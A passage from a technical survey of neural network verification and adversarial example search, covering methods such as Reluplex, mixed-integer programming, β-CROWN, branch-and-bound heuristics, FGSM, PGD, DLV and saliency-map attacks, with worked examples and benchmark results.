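Reluplex was a large advance in 2017. On eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, each with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Harder properties took much longer. For one property, which concerned the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, Reluplex completed proofs for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total and needed 1.5 million splits, roughly 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

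Mixed-integer programming gives the same problem to a solver for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with sum z, output y and range [l, u], Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

For the second neuron of the example, l = −3 and u = 3. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth constraint into y ≤ z, which combined with y ≥ z gives y = z. Setting a = 0 turns the third into y ≤ 0, so y = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the third and fourth constraints gives 2y ≤ z + 3, or y ≤ 0.5·z + 1.5. This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, so the solver's first bound on the example is again −0.2. It then improves the bound by trying a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

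Tight ranges [l, u] reduce the solver's work, because they may show that a neuron is stable and needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues first compute ranges with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. They tested the effect of tighter ranges on a digit classifier trained to be robust, at radius 0.1. With ranges computed for the perturbation region, the solver explored an average of two cases per digit, and none for at least half of the digits. With ranges computed for all valid images, the average rose to 650 cases, and the total time per digit rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

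The verifier in "Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" found the smallest change that fools a network two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier at radius 0.1, it found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Most neurons in these networks were stable, and verification time depends mainly on the unstable ones, so the networks were easier to verify than their size suggests.

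### Branch and bound

Both methods are forms of branch and bound, which alternates between bounding the margin and dividing the problem. Current verifiers usually compute the bounds with fast over-approximations such as bound propagation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic algorithm, which keeps a queue of subproblems that starts with only the original problem.

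1. Take the next subproblem from the queue and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the queue is empty, return "proved".
2. If the bound is above zero, the subproblem contains no counterexample, so go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, take the input at which the over-approximation reaches its minimum and run the network on it. If the property fails there, return this input as a counterexample.
4. If the property holds there, choose an unstable neuron, add one subproblem with that neuron on and another with it off, and go back to step 1.

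Neuron splitting divides a verification problem into two subproblems by fixing a neuron's state differently in each. Input splitting instead divides the range of an input dimension. Splitting is sound because the two subproblems together cover the original. Neuron splitting is also complete because the network has finitely many neurons, and once all their states are fixed, an exact linear program can decide each remaining subproblem.

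On the example network with c = 2.3, the first bound is −0.2, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it chooses the second neuron. With that neuron off, its output is 0 and the margin is ReLU(2·x1 + x2) + 2.3, which is at least 2.3. With it on, its output is 2·x1 − x2. The lower line with slope α = 1 replaces the first neuron's output by 2·x1 + x2, so the margin is at least

(2·x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − x2) + 2.3 = 2·x2 + 2.3,

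and therefore at least 0.3. Both bounds are positive, so two cases prove the property. The best slope for the first neuron was 0.5 before the split and is 1 in the second case, which is why verifiers optimise the slopes again for each subproblem.

Splitting the first neuron works less well, as the following table shows. All bounds in the table use the original range of −3 to 3 for the neuron that is still unstable.

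| Neuron split | State | Bound without the split condition | Bound with the split condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Off | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Second | On | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First | Off | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| First | On | −1.7 | −0.2 |

The split condition defines the part of the region where a neuron has its assumed state. For the first neuron, "off" means 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation replaces the neuron's output with 0 but still takes the minimum over the whole square, including points where the neuron is on. This can make the bound worse than it was before the split, and can even prevent completeness. With the first neuron on and the second off, the margin is 2·x1 + x2 + 2.3. Its minimum is −0.7 over the whole square, but 2.3 over the points where those states occur.

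β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, brings the split condition into the bound without solving a linear program. When the first neuron is off, its sum is zero or negative, so adding β times that sum to a lower bound can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. The result is still a valid lower bound wherever the neuron is off:

(2β − 1)·x1 + (β + 0.5)·x2 + 0.8.

Its minimum over the square is −0.7 at β = 0 and −0.2 at β = 0.5. Every permitted β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for good values as it does for the slopes α. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the two sets of numbers it optimises.

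In the example, splitting on the first neuron does not complete the proof, even with the best β. Recomputing the second neuron's range under the new condition raises the two bounds to 0.3 and −0.1, so only the case with the negative bound needs another split.

### Reusing what a closed case has shown

The basic algorithm drops a subproblem once it has proved it, but the result may be useful elsewhere in the search. If a verifier has shown that no counterexample has the first neuron on and the second off, then any counterexample must have the first neuron off or the second on. This second statement is called a conflict clause, and Boolean satisfiability solvers have long relied on such clauses.

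Reluplex already used conflicts in a simple way. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the last three at once. The verifier NeuralSAT bases its whole search on conflicts. A satisfiability procedure chooses the neurons' states, and a second procedure uses bounds to check whether those states permit a counterexample. If they don't, NeuralSAT adds a clause that rules out the same combination later.

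A cutting plane expresses such a conflict as a linear inequality. With the on/off variables from mixed-integer programming, the conflict above becomes a1 − a2 ≤ 0. The clause has no effect until one of the two neurons is fixed, but the inequality can tighten the bounds of subproblems in which both are still unstable, because it also excludes fractional values such as a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0.3. BICCOS, an addition to α,β-CROWN by Zhou and colleagues (2024), derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved. It also tries to remove from each cut the neurons that the proof did not need, because an inequality about fewer neurons rules out more patterns.

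Conflicts from one query can also apply to another. The search for the maximal safe radius, for example, takes many queries that differ only in the radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores the conflicts from each query and reuses them where this is sound. If a combination of states permits no counterexample at radius 0.05, it permits none at 0.03 either, since the smaller region lies inside the larger one. The reverse does not hold, so each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. At every step within a query, a satisfiability solver checks the states chosen so far against the inherited conflicts, which may show that the subproblem contains no counterexample or that another neuron must be on or off.

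Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and searched for the safe radius of 1,000 handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001. The number of searches that finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. Each search recorded an average of 107 conflicts, but these pruned a subproblem or fixed a neuron only about eight times. In a second experiment, they verified the controller of a simulated spacecraft and cut the input region in half whenever a query timed out. Each half lies inside the original region, so all of the original region's conflicts still apply. Over 491 queries, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. That average excludes 189 queries that Marabou solved without cutting the region, where there was nothing to reuse.

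### Which neuron to split

In the example, splitting the second neuron finished the proof, but splitting the first did not. In a large network, choosing a poor neuron to split early on can double the remaining work, and the effects of several poor choices multiply. Verifiers therefore rank the unstable neurons, much as other methods rank input dimensions.

The simplest rules use information the verifier already has. Polarity picks the neuron whose range is most evenly balanced around zero. It ranks the two neurons of the example equally because both range from −3 to 3. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and pseudo-impact favours neurons whose earlier splits had a large effect. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes longer because it shortlists candidates with BaBSR, tries a split on each, and keeps the one that gives the best bounds.

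Before choosing a neuron to split, the method in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates splitting each neuron on a shortlist of 10 or 15, then simulates a second split in each of the two resulting cases. In Marabou, it scores a split by how many other neurons become stable. If *a* neurons become stable in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that makes five neurons stable in each case scores 2.3. One that makes nine stable in one case and one in the other scores only 0.8, because the case with one stable neuron would still need a long search. The simulation takes time, so the method uses it only for the first five levels of splits, where a decision affects the most subproblems.

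The benefit of lookahead varied widely. With a limit of 30 minutes per query, it raised the number of queries that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark. On three of the four sets of digit classifiers, the count changed by six or fewer out of 500. When Davis and colleagues changed the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6, Marabou solved 36 queries instead of 47. α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved 619 queries with lookahead and 617 without it, but lookahead made the proofs that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average. Lookahead slowed one query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and sped up another from 538 to 66 seconds.

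Another approach is to learn the ranking from experience. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) trains an agent by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties. The agent receives each unstable neuron's range and its scores under existing rules, the depth of the search, and the number of splits so far. It then chooses a neuron to split and which of its two states to try first. The penalty for a choice is the number of splits the search needed below it, divided by the largest number it could have needed. Learning from scratch was too slow, so the agent first imitates the existing rules and then improves by trial and error.

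Swisa and Katz trained one agent on safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks and another on robustness queries for one of these networks, using about 5% of the queries in each case. The table gives results for the remaining queries, with each timeout counted as one hour.

| Rule | Timeouts, 170 safety queries | Average time (s) | Timeouts, 2,970 robustness queries | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
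| Learned | 23 | 693 | 122 | 328 |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 | 144 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 | 176 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 63 | 1,347 | 563 | 750 |

The learned rule was best in every column, but it was only 6% to 10% faster than polarity, which needs no training. Each agent took about two hours to train. Compared with polarity, the learned rule saved nearly 4 hours over the safety queries and 17 over the robustness queries, so it saved time overall even after training. It would not do so for a handful of queries. Swisa and Katz have not yet tested whether an agent trained on one kind of network works on another.

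### Which subproblem to visit first

The basic algorithm processes subproblems in the order it created them. If the property is true, a different order makes little difference, because the verifier has to prove every subproblem. If the property is false, the search ends at the first counterexample, and a good order can save most of the work.

Oliva, the method of Zhang and colleagues, first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It scores each subproblem by giving equal weight to the share of the network's neurons already split to reach it and how negative its bound is compared with the lowest bound found. The score includes the number of splits because a negative bound after many splits is more likely to indicate a real counterexample, since less over-approximation remains to explain it. But in a network with 3,172 neurons, twenty splits add only about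 0.003 to a score that can approach 1, so in practice the bound almost entirely determines the order. In case the score is misleading, a second version sometimes picks a less promising subproblem at random, and does so less often as the search goes on.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 690 robustness problems from five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The version that always follows the score solved 539 problems, and the partly random one solved 510. The same verifier with the basic order solved 276, NeuralSAT 343 and α,β-CROWN 307. The median speed-up over the basic order was about 2.2-fold and the largest was 81-fold, but the largest slowdown was about 50-fold.

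The comparison with the basic order is more informative because the rest of the verifier stayed the same. All the tools ran on a machine with eight CPU cores, although α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also chose radii at which their basic verifier needed to branch, which excluded problems that were easy for it.

Most of Oliva's advantage came from problems that had a counterexample, which a verifier may be able to find without branching. In the experiments by Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first ran an adversarial attack, then tried to prove the property with bounds alone, and split neurons only if both failed.

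## Searching for adversarial examples

An adversarial attack searches the perturbation region for a counterexample. Finding one proves that the network is not robust in that region, but a failed search does not prove robustness unless it covered every input. Attacks are useful because they are fast. An attack may need only a few dozen runs of the network, while a proof can take hours.

### Following the gradient

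Most attacks use the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input. For each input dimension, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the error, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here L(x, y) is the loss for input x with correct class y. The loss measures error, and training minimises it. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient ∇L with +1, −1 or 0. Every dimension with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full radius ε in the direction that raises the loss.

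If a score were a linear function of the input with weights w, this step would lower it more than any other step in the box. The drop would be ε·m·n, where n is the number of dimensions and m is the average absolute weight. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, the score falls by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.25, one digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

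The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attack computes it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general update rule, which for a box becomes

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

The vector δ is the change made so far, η is the step size, and "clip" moves any component of δ that has left the box back to the edge. The search usually starts from a random δ inside the box. FGSM is a single PGD step of size ε from δ = 0.

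FGSM fails on the example network with c = 1.7. Both sums are zero at the original input, and software usually sets the slope of ReLU to zero at that point, so the gradient is zero and the input does not move. PGD with a random start succeeds from the half of the square where the second neuron is on. From there, the steps lead to the bottom edge and then, if necessary, to the right until the margin reaches −0.3. From the other half, they end where both neurons are off and the gradient is zero. Ten random starts therefore all fail only about once in a thousand times. With c = 1.99, PGD still succeeds from the same half of the square, while a test of 1,000 random points usually finds no adversarial example.

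### Restarts and misleading gradients

Repeating the search from several random points helps because the loss of a neural network is not convex, so a search can stop at a point that is only locally the worst. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), running PGD for 100 steps without restarts lowered the accuracy of an image classifier trained to resist attacks only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then added 1,000 random restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Chance alone would rarely shift the accuracy of a sample that size by so much. However, restarts need not change which network is more vulnerable. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised the attack's success rate, but the same type of network remained more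 vulnerable.

The gradient at the original input can be a particularly poor guide. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an image classifier that Kurakin had earlier helped to train on examples from one-step attacks. Such training can succeed in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved near each training image that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. To test for the curvature, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before the gradient step, a method they called R+FGSM:

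x′ = x + α · r, then x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y)).

Each entry of r is randomly +1 or −1, and α is smaller than ε. On the example network with α = 0.5, the random step leads to one of the four points (±0.5, ±0.5). The gradient step reaches the counterexample (0.5, −1) only from (0.5, −0.5), so the attack succeeds in a quarter of attempts, while FGSM never succeeds.

The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that each network misclassified. All three attacks used the same radius and stepped towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Without an attack, both networks misclassified 22% of the images.

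| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The trained network was less robust than its low error rate under the one-step attack implied. Its gradient at the original image was less useful to an attacker than a random direction, since replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger. One-step changes computed on a different network also fooled it more often than those computed on the network itself, with an error rate of 36.3%.

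A defence against the improved attack failed in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on R+FGSM examples until it got more than 90% of them right. Its accuracy was 18% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Exhaustive search in small steps

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make search conclusive. Their tool, Deep Learning Verification (DLV), limits the changes to a finite set and checks all of them. A manipulation moves each chosen dimension up by a fixed step, down by that step, or not at all, so d dimensions allow 3^d − 1 manipulations (eight for two dimensions). DLV applies manipulations one after another from the original input until the result leaves the region, and checks the class at every point along the way. The search must try every manipulation at every point, and the boxes between neighbouring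 points must together cover the region.

On the example network, a step of 1 produces nine points, including the original. With c = 1.7, one of them, (1, −1), is a counterexample with a margin of −0.3.

If the class never changes, the network is safe for that region and that set of manipulations. This is weaker than local robustness, because the class may change and change back between two neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues show this with a network that classifies points as above or below a curve. Starting from the point (3.59, 1.11), they let each coordinate move by 1 and checked the eight resulting neighbours. All nine points had the same class, although part of the region belonged to the other class.

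The result extends to the whole continuous region only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that if the class changes anywhere in the box between two neighbouring points, those two points have different classes. Under this assumption, an exhaustive search either finds a counterexample or proves local robustness. The problem is easier for digital images because their pixels take only 256 values. With steps of one value, no valid image lies between two neighbours, so a search could in principle check every image in the region. Huang and colleagues concede that this is impractical, and that deciding whether larger steps are minimal is intractable.

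DLV therefore refines its steps by moving into deeper layers. It changes the values of hidden neurons and uses a constraint solver to look for an input that produces those values. In the example with the curve, manipulating two neurons in the first hidden layer revealed the change of class that did not appear at the nine input points.

For large networks, DLV takes further shortcuts. It manipulates only a limited number of neurons, those whose values are furthest from the layer's average, and divides them into small groups called features. Taken together, 150 neurons would have 3^150 − 1 possible manipulations, a 72-digit number, whereas a group of five has only 242. Handling the groups one at a time assumes that they affect the output independently. The example network violates this assumption if x1 and x2 are in separate groups, because x1 has no effect until x2 changes.

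A "safe" verdict from DLV depends on its settings. On a digit classifier, DLV changed the class of most images by altering at most 100 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. With a limit of 40, it reported images as safe through to the output layer. As an attack, DLV had no clear advantage over FGSM. Over 500 digits, it found counterexamples for 52.3% when it could alter 75 hidden values and for 98% when it could alter 450, taking one to two minutes per image. FGSM reached 97.2% at radius 0.4 and was much faster, but its changes were larger on average.

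### Games and Lipschitz constants

DLV normally handles features in a fixed order, which can miss smaller changes. It can also explore many orders with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sequences of moves and returns more often to promising ones. Later work from the same group treats the search as a game in which one player picks an image feature and the other picks how to change its pixels. The feature-guided method of Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) finds features with a standard image-processing algorithm, so the attack does not need the network's weights. Any counterexample it finds is genuine. Tree search converges to the best strategy as the number of samples grows without limit, but a search stopped after a finite number proves nothing about the inputs it has not tried.

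A Lipschitz constant K can rule out counterexamples between the tested points. The margins at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. If the margin at a tested point is above K·r, no counterexample lies within distance r of that point. This replaces DLV's assumption of minimal steps with a condition that a verifier can check.

For the example network and L∞ distance, K = 3. Dividing the square into 16 equal cells puts every point within 0.25 of the centre of its cell. With c = 2.3, the lowest margin at a centre is 0.8, so the margin on the whole square is at least 0.8 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.05. Because this bound is positive, running the network at the 16 centres and knowing K is enough to prove the property.

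An estimate of the constant below its true value can lead to a false proof, while one that is too high only requires more test points. Adding up the absolute weights along all paths through the example network gives K = 6, which is valid but raises the number of cells needed from 16 to 196. The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle, as it is for any method that cuts the region into boxes. With four cells per dimension, the number of test points for an image of 784 pixels would have 473 digits.

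The game-based method of Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) uses Lipschitz constants to bracket the maximal safe radius. Each counterexample gives an upper limit, and a second, systematic search gives a lower limit. DeepGO (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) finds the lowest and highest values of an output to within a chosen error. It places more test points where the Lipschitz constant still allows an extreme value. The guarantee covers the continuous region and does not require ReLU neurons, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that vary.

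### Attacking before proving

Current verifiers often run an attack first, because a counterexample makes a proof unnecessary and a failed attack usually takes little time. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while the winner found 1,182, so basic PGD was enough for most of the known violations. NNV tests a fixed number of sample inputs before it starts a proof, and Agate runs an attack and a proof in parallel.

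In *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) run a greedy search that needs no gradients before using Reluplex. The search changes one dimension at a time, keeps a change if it narrows the gap between the two highest scores, and halves the step when no change narrows it. On the example network, three steps of 0.5 lead from (0, 0) to (0.5, −1), although the gradient at (0, 0) is zero. They also started with the inputs that had the smallest gap between the two highest scores, which produced the same number of counterexamples at least ten times faster than using random inputs. Choosing inputs this way helps to show that a network has weak points, but not to verify an input that someone else has specified.

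SobolBox relies on search alone. It treats the network as a black box and proceeds as follows:

1. It spreads test points through the region with a Sobol sequence, which fills space more evenly than random sampling, and stops if any point is a counterexample.
2. It takes the points with the most extreme outputs and refines them, first with a global optimiser and then with a local one.
3. It checks the refined points and searches around them for violations.
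4. It compares the range of outputs it has found with the property, and reports "unsat" if that range excludes a violation.

The last step is unsound because the range contains only outputs that the search reached. Suppose the search finds a lowest margin of 0.05 on the example network with c = 1.99. SobolBox then reports "unsat" because the range contains no violation, although the true minimum is −0.01.

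The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 "unsat" answers in 2026 and recorded two of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. This low count is limited evidence of reliability, because the true answer to most competition problems is unknown and a false "unsat" is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The benchmark SoundnessBench includes some counterexamples that are hard to find because they were constructed to evade PGD.

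### Trying the most vulnerable class first

A classifier with ten classes can mislabel an input in nine ways, and a counterexample for any one of them shows that the network is not robust. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Guo, Wan and colleagues therefore treat each incorrect class as a separate subproblem and start with the one most likely to have a counterexample.

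They estimate this from bounds on the scores over the whole region. A rival's affinity is the upper bound on its score minus the lower bound on the correct class's score. If the result is negative, the rival can never win and the verifier can skip it. In one of their examples, the correct class scores between 1 and 14, and the three rivals have these ranges:

| Rival | Range of scores | Affinity | Treatment |
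|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 24 | 23 | Verify first |
| B | −11 to 0 | Negative | Skip |
| C | −4 to 8 | 7 | Verify second |

Affinity overstates the danger because the two bounds may occur at different inputs. Subtracting the linear bounds on the scores before taking the maximum shows that A can lead the correct class by at most 12 and C by at most 2. The ranking stays the same here, but loose bounds can also rank the rivals poorly. In one experiment, the rival ranked fourth had counterexamples more often than the one ranked first.

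The ranking of rival classes depends on the radius as well as the image. One picture of a 7 could not be misclassified at the smallest radius shown. At a larger radius it was most vulnerable to being misclassified as a 3, and at a still larger one, as a 9. Ranking the classes only by their scores on the original image would put 3 first at every radius.

The method preserves the soundness and completeness of the verifier it is added to, because it skips a rival only when guaranteed bounds rule it out. Guo and colleagues tested it with four verifiers and measured the speed-up as the time saved divided by the time still needed. The speed-up reached 218 for DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, but most of that gain came from skipping rivals. Neurify already skipped impossible rivals, so its speed-up of at most 4.55 reflects the benefit of the order alone. The advantage disappears as the radius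 grows and fewer rivals can be ruled out. On a small digit classifier, the time DeepZ needed for 99 images fell from 19.2 to 1.4 seconds at the smallest radius, but stayed at 19.8 seconds at the largest.

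## Ranking input dimensions to find adversarial examples

A search can try the most influential input dimensions first, just as it can try the most vulnerable class first. The best ranking makes changing the first few dimensions as likely as possible to change the class. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, so testing every group would take far too long, and a ranking heuristic quickly scores each dimension separately. A poor ranking wastes time or makes the search miss a counterexample, but it cannot produce a false one.

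Some rules use only the input, while others also use the training data or the network's derivatives. These rules can order the dimensions quite differently. The examples below use the four-dimensional input (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4), where each value is on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Distance from the average value

DLV, the search tool described in the previous section, ranks the dimensions of a layer in three steps:

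1. Average all the values in the layer.
2. Compute how far each value lies from that average.
3. Select the dimensions with the largest distances.

The average in the example is 0.4 and the distances are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0, so the dimensions are ranked 3, 1, 2, 4. Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values carry more explicit information, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried derivatives taken across several layers and found them less effective, but they give no figures.

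Smith describes a case where the reasoning is plausible, a photograph of a brown cat on a green field. Most pixels are grass, so the average color is close to green and the cat's pixels stand out.

The rule fails when the dimensions have different units. For example, a network might estimate a house's value from its previous price of 300,000 dollars, its 4 rooms and its floor area of 120 square metres. The average of these numbers is about 100,041, so the price ranks first. If the price is entered as 0.3 million dollars, the average is about 41 and the floor area ranks first, although the house is the same. The rule also cannot rank the inputs of the two-dimensional example network, because two numbers are always equally far from their average.

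When DLV applies the rule to the input layer, the order does not depend on the network, but in a hidden layer it does, because the network's weights determine the values being compared.

### Distance from another class

Smith proposed a rule that uses the training data, called specification-guided search or IntelliFeature. It looks for the dimensions in which the input differs most from a typical member of the nearest other class:

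1. Average the training inputs of each class.
2. Subtract the input from each average, leaving out the input's own class.
3. Keep the difference with the smallest straight-line length.
4. Rank the dimensions by the size of their entries in that difference.

Suppose the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4) belongs to class A, and the averages of the other two classes are (0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4) for B and (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) for C. Subtracting the input from each average gives (0.1, 0.5, −0.3, 0) for B, with length 0.59, and (0.8, −0.1, −0.7, 0.4) for C, with length 1.14. B is nearer, so the dimensions are ranked by the absolute size of their differences from B, which gives the order 2, 3, 1, 4.

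The text of the thesis describes step 4 as sorting by magnitude, but the printed algorithm sorts the signed differences from highest to lowest. That would give the order 2, 1, 4, 3, which puts the second-largest difference in magnitude last. On a greyscale image, the signed version would rank pixels that are darker than in the other class above those that are brighter. Smith does not say which version the experiments used.

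The rule assumes that an average represents its class. If half the cars in a training set are black and half are white, the average car is grey and may resemble none of them. The rule also doesn't account for what the network has learned, so it can give a high rank to a dimension that doesn't affect the network's output. It compares prices with prices and rooms with rooms, but it still ranks a difference of 10,000 dollars above a difference of three rooms unless the user rescales the inputs first.

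### The size of the gradient

The network's derivatives can also provide a ranking. Smith's gradient rule computes the gradient of the loss at the centre of the region and sorts the dimensions by the absolute value of their entries, largest first. If the gradient for the four-dimensional input is (0.02, −0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the order is 2, 4, 3, 1. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to rank any number of dimensions.

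The order is reliable only near the point where the gradient was computed. On the two-dimensional example network, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the rule gives no order. At (0.1, −0.5), the margin has slopes of size 2 in x1 and 1 in x2, so x1 ranks first. At (0.5, −0.5), the sizes are 0 and 2, so x1 ranks last.

The size of the gradient also does not reflect how far an input value can move. A pixel at 0.95 with a large gradient towards white can rise by only 0.05, so a pixel with a smaller gradient and more room to move may have a larger effect.

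### Saliency maps

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced a ranking for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. Their method is now known as the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input dimension. For each dimension i, the attack computes two numbers: aᵢ, the derivative of the target class's score, and bᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of all the other scores. If the attack works by increasing pixel values, the saliency of dimension i is

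aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A high saliency means that increasing the dimension raises the target's score and lowers the others. Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. The first two pixels in this table come from an example by Papernot and colleagues, and the other two were added for comparison.

| Pixel | Derivative of the target's score | Sum of the other derivatives | Saliency alone |
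|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| R | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| S | 1 | −3 | 3 |

P and Q score zero individually, but their derivatives sum to 4.5 and −5.9, which gives the pair a saliency of 26.55. The next best pair, P and S, scores 17.4. Pairing lets one pixel make up for a small flaw in the other. It does not detect pixels that matter only in combination, because it adds derivatives that each measure the effect of changing one pixel alone.

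The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the map and repeats until the network gives the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. It never undoes a change. Papernot and colleagues ran it on 30,000 handwritten digits with each of the nine wrong classes as the target. With the limit set at 14.5% of the pixels, it succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. A version that darkened pixels succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The altered pixels are visible, but people still named about 90% of the digits correctly when no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed.

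Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation on larger inputs. A handwritten digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while an image with 150,528 input dimensions has about 11 billion pairs. Papernot and colleagues generated each adversarial digit in less than a second, but Huang and colleagues reported about ten minutes per digit for a run covering ten classes, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also describes the attack as very slow. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced variants of the attack, including one without a fixed target class.

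When Huang and colleagues ran JSMA on the same 500 digits as DLV, it found counterexamples for 99% of them at an average straight-line distance of 0.11. DLV's average was 0.27 at its most successful setting. JSMA, which ranks dimensions by derivatives, needed much smaller changes than DLV with its own ranking rule, even though Huang and colleagues found that derivatives worked less well inside DLV. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranking, because DLV changed values in the first hidden layer and JSMA changed pixels.

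### Smith's comparison with DLV

To isolate the effect of the ranking, Smith built IntelliFeature into DLV and left the rest of the search unchanged. Both versions searched for a counterexample around the same images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average with DLV's rule, then the average with IntelliFeature.

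| Dataset | Images | Dimensions per group | Time (s) | Euclidean distance | Pixel-by-pixel difference | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 5 | 39 / 43 | 7.68 / 6.71 | 10.04% / 11.42% | 34.24% / 51.06% |
| MNIST | 50 | 10 | 689 / 620 | 7.75 / 5.85 | 9.97% / 9.34% | 44.00% / 63.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 852 / 694 | 6.11 / 5.80 | 23.35% / 8.32% | 46.73% / 45.19% |
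| GTSRB | 50 | 5 | 825 / 152 | 4.01 / 6.02 | 21.39% / 6.44% | 48.11% / 54.21% |

The clearest gain was on traffic signs, where the average time fell from 825 to 152 seconds. The counterexamples there were also 50% further from the original images, so they are less informative about how small a change can fool the network. Smith suggests that the search kept changing the same few dimensions and so moved away from the original image faster.

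The other differences in time are smaller. IntelliFeature was four seconds slower on the 20 digits and 10% faster on the 50 digits with larger groups. Without any measure of spread, it is hard to tell whether these differences are due to chance, since a few slow images can shift an average over 20 or 50.

Smith considers a counterexample more valuable if the network is confident in its mistake, because it exposes a more serious weakness. Confidence rose markedly on digits but fell slightly on CIFAR-10. Smith attributes the fall to colour, because each change to a colour image can go wrong in more directions. But GTSRB images are also in colour, and confidence rose from 48% to 54% on them.

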